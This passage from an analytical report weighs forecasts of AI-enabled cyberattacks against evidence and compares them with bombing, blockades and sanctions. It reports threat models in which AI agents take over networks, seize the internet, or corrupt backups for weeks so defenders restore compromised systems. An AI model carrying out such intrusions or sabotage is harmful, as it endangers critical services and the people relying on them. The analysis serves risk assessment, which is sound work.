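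Stanciuc adds that the International Monetary Fund had reached a similar conclusion in May. Stanciuc treats the two warnings as independent, but they are only partly so because the fund is a member of the board. Bailey had also asked Anthropic to brief the board on its Mythos model, so officials may have relied in part on a developer's account of its own product.

Bailey urged banks and their suppliers to prepare for a failure that hits many firms at once, and to be able to rebuild their systems on empty machines. According to Martin, Britain's National Risk Register for 2026 describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. Governments write such scenarios for planning, which doesn't mean they expect them to happen.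 Martin also reported on 1 September that software companies were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly published flaws.

Britain's NCSC made a more specific prediction in its annual review in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency strongly expects ransomware attacks on critical British infrastructure to involve AI-powered malware by 2028. One such attack on a hospital's office computers would be enough to fulfil this prediction, even if it did no more damage than ordinary ransomware would have.

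### A forecast that reached its deadline

In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked volunteers to estimate the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure before 1 July 2026. The attack had to take place in one of 19 large countries, make substantial use of AI and come from a hacking group with ties to a government. Spying alone didn't count. A service failure of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant disruption.

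Sixty-seven people took part, and their final combined forecast was 4 per cent. The organisers ruled that no such attack had happened. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The 4 per cent forecast scores 0.0016, and a forecast of one in three would have scored 0.11.

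The result is weaker evidence than the score suggests. The 4 per cent was the last figure before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. The forecasters' December estimate would have been a better test of their foresight. The list of countries also left out Poland, where hackers linked to Russian intelligence attacked energy sites ten days after the question opened and may have used a program partly written by AI. The attack might not have qualified even if Poland had been listed, but the omission shows how much a forecast can depend on the exact terms of the question.

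### Forecasts for 2027

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might seize control of the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Antena 3 reports that he thought a swarm might be capable of this within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, is 20 times the usual estimate for NotPetya and close to the loss in the mildest version of the Lloyd's blackout. Amodei was describing what agents might become able to do, so he could be right even if nobody ever used them this way.

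A month later, according to Entrepreneur, Axios reported that many people inside AI companies expected a catastrophic AI event within six to 12 months. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that knocked out financial services, internet access or possibly power and water. OpenAI said it prepares for such scenarios but that they "are not treated as inevitable".

In November, Axios reported on interviews with more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity. According to the Greek news site ot.gr, they included both strong supporters and harsh critics of AI. They broadly agreed that attacks on companies and infrastructure would become constant, more sophisticated and very disruptive over the next 18 months. They compared outages in 2027 to bad weather that people would have to get used to. Their milder expectations included a day without banking or flights. Earlier,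 in February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported that former officials and leading experts agreed a major AI-enabled cyberattack "is coming", but gave no date.

The most precise estimate in the same November article came from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which said it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance that an attack would destabilise the economy within a year. It is unclear how much damage would count. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg says the forecast was for an attack with serious economic consequences. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover might meet that lower standard, but it didn't destabilise the British economy.

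No cyberattack destabilised a large economy in the ten years to 2025. A simple rule for estimating the yearly chance of an event with no precedent adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of years, which gives 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Bridgewater's estimate is about four times as high. That could be reasonable if AI has greatly increased the danger, since the record comes almost entirely from a period when AI agents couldn't take over a company's network.

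Bridgewater has money at stake, which gives it a reason to think carefully. But an investor can prepare for a disaster without believing it is likely. If an attack would ruin the fund and protection is cheap, buying protection makes sense whether the chance of an attack is 5 per cent or 33.

Bill Gates's forecast is much easier to meet. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he said in December that he would be extremely surprised if even one week in the next few years passed without a significant cyberattack in the news. Such attacks may already make the news every week. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, reported on at least six attacks or their consequences. The targets included a children's hospital in Canada, public services in Norway and casinos in Slovenia.

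### Why some experts doubt the worst forecasts

Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea of a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur. He was objecting to one extreme scenario, so someone could agree with him and still expect AI to cause expensive attacks on banks or power companies.

Robert Lee of Dragos takes a position between the two. According to Adevărul, he thinks the danger is less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. He worries that talk of AI acting alone distracts from the people who already use it to attack companies. He also thinks defenders could win but won't.

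The historical record favours the sceptics. Two RAND analysts announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and *AI and Cyber*, a February 2025 article from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the decades of exaggerated fears that followed. Sulmeyer's *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* explains why hackers have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects. They struggle to predict what an attack will do, secrecy rules make it harder for governments to plan one, and few people have the necessary skill. AI agents could ease the shortage of skilled people, but it is less clear that they could predict an attack's effects, and they wouldn't remove the secrecy rules.

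In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published in 2025, the researcher John Halstead pointed out that the most expensive cyberattack had cost only about $10 billion, and that most very large ones cost hundreds of millions. That is still a good reason for caution about forecasts of $200 billion. He also thought a major attack would require more independent work in unfamiliar surroundings than AI could manage. The 2026 tests weakened that argument, because agents took over a well-protected simulated network that had no planted attack route.

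A study of online crime forums found little sign that AI was turning beginners into capable hackers. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, most forum members lacked the basic skills to use AI effectively for crime, and many used it for routine administration. But the study covered activity only to the end of 2025, before ARTEX existed. Skilled gangs and government hackers also have little reason to discuss their methods on such forums.

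### Would a divided power grid limit the damage?

The United States has thousands of electricity companies and no single switch for the whole grid. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Axios interviews, experts thought an attack that blacked out a region would probably require a government's involvement. They also expected the division of the grid to keep many failures within one region.

An intruder who controls one power company's computers doesn't control its neighbour's, and each additional company means more work and another chance of discovery. This is a good reason to doubt that one break-in could cause a nationwide blackout. But the companies' power lines are connected, so a failure at one company can spread to others even if the intruder never reaches their computers. In August 2003, problems that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and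 Canada.

Separate companies may also buy the same equipment, as the owners of the supermarkets hit in the refrigeration attacks did. Even a failure that stays within one region could matter nationally if the region is large enough. The area in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, for example, produces almost a third of US output.

### Who gets asked, and what they have to gain

Axios's fifty interviews are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because many of the interviewees have probably read the same test results and FBI warnings. Journalists also tend to interview people who work on a threat, and those people usually consider it serious. The article appeared soon after the Microsoft, FAA and Chase outages, which may have made its warnings more persuasive to readers, even though cyberattacks apparently caused none of the outages.

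Officials have their own reason to err towards caution. A regulator may lose their job for failing to warn of a real attack, but may only look foolish for warning of one that never comes. Official warnings can still be right, but they are less informative than forecasts from someone penalised equally for both kinds of mistake.

AI developers can gain from alarm about their own products. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 people who signed an open letter in August 2026 about a "limited window" to improve defences. Such a warning advertises the models' capabilities and encourages organisations to buy AI for defence. It could also lead governments to restrict the models, which would hurt the developers.

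Security companies profit more directly. The Daily Upside's *Act Now or Pay Later* reports that CrowdStrike's shares rose by 20 per cent on the day of the letter, and that shares in three leading security companies had more than doubled in a year. The letter may not have caused CrowdStrike's rise, because the company had published strong results the day before. AI can also threaten these companies. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that their shares plunged in February after Anthropic released a security tool.

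The sceptics' employers also have commercial interests. Expel monitors customers' networks and Dragos protects industrial equipment, so both could lose business if customers spent their money preparing for an AI takeover instead. So could ESET, which sells antivirus software. One of its experts argues in Computer Weekly's *ESET* that criminals don't need fully autonomous AI because they can still find plenty of easy targets. Nearly everyone with detailed knowledge has a commercial interest, so it is a poor way to decide who is right.

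### What would count by the end of 2027

Several of these forecasts need a threshold before anyone can check them. The table suggests some.

| Forecast | Evidence for it by the end of 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC: AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028 | Investigators find such malware in at least one attack | Thorough investigations of many attacks find none |
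| Bridgewater: one-in-three chance of a destabilising attack by November 2027 | An attack visibly lowers a large country's quarterly output | No such attack, but only weakly |
| Amodei: a swarm able to take over the internet by March to September 2027 | Agents seize computers at thousands of organisations, or do so in a realistic test | The best agents still fail in realistic tests after September |
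| AI company insiders: a catastrophic event by April to October 2027 | An AI-enabled attack stops payments, internet access or power for millions of people | No such event by the end of October |
| Axios interviewees: constant, disruptive attacks by May 2028 | Attacks stop essential services much more often than in 2026 | The number stays flat or falls |
| Notch: an internet takeover is far-fetched | Agents never spread far beyond a few networks | Agents take over large parts of the internet |
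| Lee: a serious danger, mainly from people using AI | Losses grow, and people direct the worst attacks | Losses shrink, or agents acting alone cause the worst attack |
| Experts on the US grid: many failures stay regional | Any blackout caused by hackers stays in one region | Hackers cut power in several distant regions at once |

A year without a destabilising attack would be only weak evidence against Bridgewater's estimate of a one in three chance. Such a year would have a 67 per cent chance of happening if that estimate were right, and a 92 per cent chance if the historical rate of 8 per cent still held, which makes it only about 1.4 times as likely under the historical rate. An attack would be stronger evidence, because it is about four times as likely under Bridgewater's estimate as under the historical rate.

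Any test of these forecasts should also count stolen money separately. Antena 3 mentions a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, and a much larger theft could seem to confirm Amodei's figure without stopping any production.

Investigators would also have to establish what AI contributed. If hackers again used default passwords to stop hundreds of machines, the loss would fit the predictions of more disruption but wouldn't support the claim that AI caused it. If companies respond to the warnings by repairing their systems and nothing happens, the forecasters may still have been right about the danger at the time. To find out, researchers would need to count failed attacks, which companies rarely publish.

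## Comparison with bombing, blockade and sanctions

Conventional attacks have damaged countries far more than any recorded cyberattack or AI failure. But a government might choose a less damaging method because it is cheaper, easier to deny or less likely to start a war. A fair comparison has to cover the size and duration of the loss, whether it is reversible, how well the attacker controls it, how easily the victim can identify the attacker, and the cost and likelihood of the attack.

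### What conventional attacks have cost

Ukraine's output fell by about 29 per cent in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Bombing caused only part of the fall. Russia also occupied farmland and factories, blocked Ukraine's ports for months and drove millions of people abroad. The economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023 but was still roughly a quarter smaller than before the invasion.

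Ukraine's power grid has been both bombed and hacked, which allows a closer comparison of the two methods. In spring 2024, Russian missiles and drones destroyed or damaged plants with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts, roughly half of the country's peak demand the previous winter. The hackers who attacked a substation near Kyiv in 2016 cut off 0.2 gigawatts for just over an hour. Even if the strikes deprived Ukraine of only a tenth of what the plants could have produced in a month, the loss was more than 2,500 times as large as the one the hackers caused.

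The disruption of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 hurt countries far from the fighting. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through this channel between Iran and Oman, according to Middle East Eye. After the war with Iran closed it, world oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March. The International Energy Agency called this "the largest disruption in history", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

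In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.2 percentage points, to 3.1 per cent, according to Axios' *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns* (2026). The cut understates the loss. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IMF would have raised its forecast to 3.4 per cent without the Iran war. The difference of 0.3 points is about $350 billion, or 35 times the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest forecast cut, at 2.8 points.

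These figures are forecasts from the second month of the war, and they assumed that oil prices would fall. They also reflect more than the closure of the strait. In *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*, Gourinchas (2026), the IMF's chief economist, points to serious damage at oil and gas facilities. That damage made the disruption harder to reverse. Argus Media reported that a ceasefire on 7 April did not reopen the strait, and CNA described shipping as still "muted" on 27 April.

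Sanctions have had less predictable results. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted trade. In April, the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. Official figures put the fall at roughly 1 to 2 per cent, and growth returned in 2023, helped by oil exports and military spending. Iran had fewer willing buyers for its oil, and its exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018.

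Economists can only model the effects of a blockade of Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a year-long blockade would lower world output by 5 per cent and Taiwan's by about 12 per cent. Much of the world's manufacturing relies on Taiwanese chips, so the result depends on how soon companies could replace them. Economies sometimes adapt better than modellers expect, as Russia's did.

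### Why sceptics think cyberattacks achieve less

Rid (2011), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, compared cyberattacks with the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's idea of war. Clausewitz held that an act of war is violent, has a political purpose and forces an enemy to do something. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His argument is more about how to classify cyberattacks than how much damage they could do, since nonviolent measures such as sanctions can also impoverish a country.

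The political scientist Erik Gartzke asks what an attacker would gain. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke gives three reasons why a cyberattack would rarely win concessions by itself:

- Victims can repair most of the damage quickly, so they have little reason to give in.
- An attacker has to prove that a threat is real, but the proof shows the victim what to fix. The United States could reveal its stealth bombers without making them much less useful, whereas a hacker who reveals a way into a network may lose it.
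- An anonymous attacker can't collect a concession, because the victim doesn't know whom to satisfy.

Gartzke accepts that a temporary failure can help an army that is ready to exploit it. He therefore expects cyberattacks to favour countries that are already strong, a conclusion he repeats in the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar*.

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why the attacks themselves often disappoint. Hackers want to act quickly, cause serious effects and keep control of the target and the damage. Gaining on one of these usually costs them something on the others, because working in secret inside someone else's system takes time and leaves room for mistakes. He tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine:

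| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff had backups the hackers had overlooked |
| Three power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut of up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes | Manual control; hackers also entered addresses in the wrong order |
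| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | The malware escaped to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims | Hackers restricted its spread |

NotPetya is the only cyberattack that Maschmeyer credits with a measurable effect on the balance of power. He puts the damage at about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's GDP in 2017, compared with the 29 per cent fall in GDP in 2022. His source for the 0.5 per cent is a Ukrainian news article published 11 days after the attack, so the figure can only be an early projection.

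The theory fits these cases, but it is hard to disprove because, with three variables, almost any disappointing attack must have fallen short on at least one. The same hacking group, Sandworm, also carried out four of the five operations. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that Maschmeyer leaves out several important factors when he judges cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more urgent and important. If he is right, they would be least reliable at the start of a war, when a government would most want them to work.

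Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that whether the attacker has the advantage must be judged separately for each operation, by comparing the attacker's benefits and costs with the defender's. She disputes the common assumption that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one weakness. Skilled labour is the largest cost on both sides, so a well-managed organisation can make itself much harder to attack.

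Slayton also finds that causing physical damage costs the attacker far more than breaking in. Stuxnet's developers had to learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, and engineers often don't write such knowledge down. She estimates that the operation cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. Both sides valued the programme so highly that the attack may still have seemed worthwhile. In a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Brandon Valeriano calls Stuxnet a likely outlier, which would make it a weak basis for a general rule. Slayton's point about labour doesn't depend on Stuxnet, however, and is the part of her argument that AI affects most.

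### Would AI remove these limits?

In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues claim that AI could make cyberattacks as damaging as bombardment. They presented the paper at a Harvard and MIT conference, and Harvard's repository hosts it, but they work for Cisco, RAND and the AI security company Dreadnode. Dreadnode builds AI agents for offensive hacking, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that such agents are powerful.

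The paper argues that cyberattacks have been weak because skilled people are scarce. AI agents could watch thousands of targets, replace each way in as defenders close it, and keep attacking after a human team would have run out of time or methods. Attackers would then lose less control when they acted faster or caused more damage, although the paper leaves open whether AI would end this trade-off or only ease it.

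The Ukrainian power cut of 2015 gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save hackers. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers took about five months to get from the first phishing emails to the industrial control software, and another 14 to learn how to use it. If AI had cut the first stage to a week and left the second unchanged, they would still have needed more than 14 months. AI could also speed up the second stage where manuals exist, but it can't read what engineers never wrote down. An AI agent might have noticed that the addresses in the 2016 attack were in the wrong order, but it might also have made up a detail about the equipment, as Claude did about passwords in 2025.

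Attacks on Iranian petrol stations are better evidence that hackers can strike the same target twice. In October 2021, hackers whom Bahrami and colleagues link to Israel disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 stations. In December 2023 they disabled about 70 per cent, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. This counts against Gartzke's view that attackers usually can't reuse a method. The attacks don't show what AI adds, because the first came before capable AI agents existed and the paper gives no evidence that the hackers used AI in either.

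Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public example of a complete AI-enabled campaign of the kind they describe. They also found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour resulting from the attacks they attribute to Israel.

### Attackers against repair crews

The paper's central claim is that if attackers disable equipment faster than crews can restore it, the amount out of service keeps growing, and normally reversible damage becomes permanent in practice.

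Suppose a country has 300 substations. Attackers can shut down 15 a day, and repair crews can restore 10. The result depends on what happens after a repair:

| Assumption | Most substations out of service at once | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can break into repaired substations again | Almost all, after about two months | None until the attack ends |
| Each repair also closes the way in | 100, after 20 days | Complete after 30 days |
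| Staff can run half of them by hand straight away | 7 or 8 | Within a day |
| The attack destroys parts and there are no spares | All 300, after 20 days | Many months or years |

The attackers are equally fast in every row, so speed alone does not make disruption permanent. They also have to keep finding new ways into the same equipment, or break something that nobody can replace.

In answer to both, Bahrami and colleagues argue that an agent could corrupt backup files for weeks before the attack, so that engineers restore a system the attacker still controls. This is a serious danger for an organisation that keeps all its backups online, but a much smaller one if it keeps disconnected copies and tests them regularly. The longer an agent stays in the system, the more chances defenders have to find it.

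Physical destruction would be harder to recover from. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers used commands alone to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid at the wrong moment. Replacing the largest transformers takes 18 months to three years, according to Bahrami and colleagues. But the test used a custom setup against a single generator, and an attack on a whole grid would have to defeat the safety equipment at dozens of sites. A country with spare transformers could also recover much sooner.

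The paper proposes comparing hacking with bombing by the ratio of attack speed to recovery speed. The idea is useful, but nobody has measured either speed in a real campaign. AI tests measure success on simulated networks, not how many power stations an attacker could disable in a day. Bahrami and colleagues say there is no established repair time for a grid under continuous attack because nobody has tested repairs under those conditions.

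Bombing must also outpace repairs, and Russia has repeatedly struck Ukrainian power stations that engineers had fixed. A software repair can stop the next intrusion, but a repaired turbine is just as vulnerable to a missile as before. Russia's strikes are limited mainly by its supply of missiles and drones and by Ukrainian air defences.

AI can speed up repairs as well. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and fixed 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to gain more for now, because defenders must follow purchasing and safety rules. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments on both sides and makes no overall prediction. For computer networks, the outcome may well depend on who installs fixes faster. For power stations, AI would also have to overcome manual controls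 and the shortage of written engineering knowledge.

### Threats and deniability

Blockades and sanctions are public, so the target knows who imposed them and what might end them. This gives whoever imposed them bargaining power. A cyberattack usually lacks this advantage if the attacker wants to stay hidden.

Withdrawing access to AI works much more like a sanction. In June 2026, everyone knew which government had restricted Anthropic's models and could restore them. The restriction was imprecise, since American customers lost access too. But of the four channels, dependence is the easiest for a state to use as a threat, because the state can carry out the threat and still be able to repeat it. Repeated use would encourage customers to find other suppliers, though.

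Bahrami and colleagues think AI could also make threats of cyberattack more credible. A state would not have to reveal a specific flaw if it could show that its AI agents always find new ones. Published tests already provide some of that proof, but the target also learns of the threat from them and can use similar models to search its own systems for flaws. The target would still have reason to doubt that the attacker could break into its power stations' systems on a chosen day.

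Deniability matters more to a government that wants to weaken an enemy without making demands. Investigators can often identify hackers eventually, but they can usually tell who fired a missile much sooner. The delay in identifying hackers may protect the attacker from retaliation. It can also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country, the danger that RAND's exercise exposed.

### Use alongside physical attacks

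Bahrami and colleagues accept that cyberattacks have so far mostly played a supporting part in wars. They cite Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, where cyberattacks probably helped but ground forces were decisive. In June 2025, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, hackers erased data at Bank Sepah, which handles pay for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The next day they took $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it. Destroying the money instead of keeping it suggests a military or political aim.

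When a target has a backup, a missile strike and a cyberattack together can do more damage than the two would do separately. Suppose either of two pumping stations can supply a city with water. A missile that destroys one causes no shortage, and neither does a hacker who stops the other. If both happen on the same day, the city has no water.

Cyberattacks and bombing can also overlap, since a hacker cannot switch off a power station that a missile has already destroyed. Cyberattacks therefore add most when they disable what the bombing has missed, such as backup communications or the software that directs repair crews. This requires good timing, which has been one of hackers' main weaknesses. AI agents might improve the timing by keeping several ways into a network open at once, although nobody has shown this in a war.

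### Cost and likelihood

An AI agent's attempt to attack a simulated network can cost less than $200, while a cruise missile can cost more than a million dollars. This comparison understates the cost of an effective cyberattack, because the AI figure leaves out the spies, engineers and test equipment that an attack on machinery may need. Most of Stuxnet's cost, for example, was for intelligence. Countries that impose blockades or sanctions lose trade, and a blockade also risks war.

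Smaller attacks are much more common than wars, so they can cause as much loss on average. For example, a country might face a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a war that costs 25 per cent of its annual output. It might also suffer a cyberattack every second year that costs 0.05 per cent. The average loss from each type of attack is 0.025 per cent a year. But the country could absorb the cyberattacks from its normal income, whereas the war might destroy it as a state. AI would change this comparison if it made cyberattacks much more frequent or allowed a single one to do far more damage.

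The table covers the four channels and the conventional cases. Evidence is "strong" if the records are good, "partial" if they are incomplete or disputed, and "weak" if the claim rests mainly on reasoning. "Model" marks a calculated result. The entries for the four channels include cases without AI, because no recorded loss shows how much AI would add.

| Threat | Size of loss | Duration and reversibility | Attacker's control | Attribution | Cost to attacker | Likelihood |
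|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Close to zero for false reports (strong) | Prices recover in minutes; bank runs may not reverse (strong) | Poor (partial) | Often unclear (partial) | Low for a false report (partial) | Brief shocks common, lasting ones rare (partial) |
| Infrastructure | 0.06% of annual UK output; perhaps 0.5% in Ukraine (partial) | Hours to weeks, usually reversible (strong) | Often poor (partial) | Possible, but slow (partial) | Low for break-ins, high for physical damage (partial) | Small disruptions common (strong) |
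| Dependence | Probably small in June 2026 (weak) | Under three weeks, fully reversed (strong) | Quick to start and stop, hard to aim (strong) | Immediate for official orders (strong) | Lost sales and trust (partial) | One major AI case (strong) |
| Corrupted decisions | No national loss recorded (weak) | Unknown (weak) | Probably poor (weak) | Probably difficult (weak) | Unknown (weak) | Unknown (weak) |
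| Invasion and bombing, Ukraine | 29% of output in 2022 (strong) | Years (strong) | Good for single targets, poor for the whole war (partial) | Immediate (strong) | Very high (strong) | Rare (strong) |
| Closure of Hormuz, 2026 | 0.3% of world output (model) | March to at least late April; slow to reverse (strong) | Poor, with losses worldwide (strong) | Immediate (strong) | High (partial) | Rare (strong) |
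| Sanctions on Russia | Economy shrank by 1–2%, partly due to sanctions (partial) | Years, reversible by decision (partial) | Moderate (partial) | Public (strong) | Lost trade (strong) | Common, but rarely on this scale (strong) |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 5% of world output (model) | One year (model) | Poor, with losses worldwide (model) | Immediate (weak) | Very high (weak) | Unknown (weak) |
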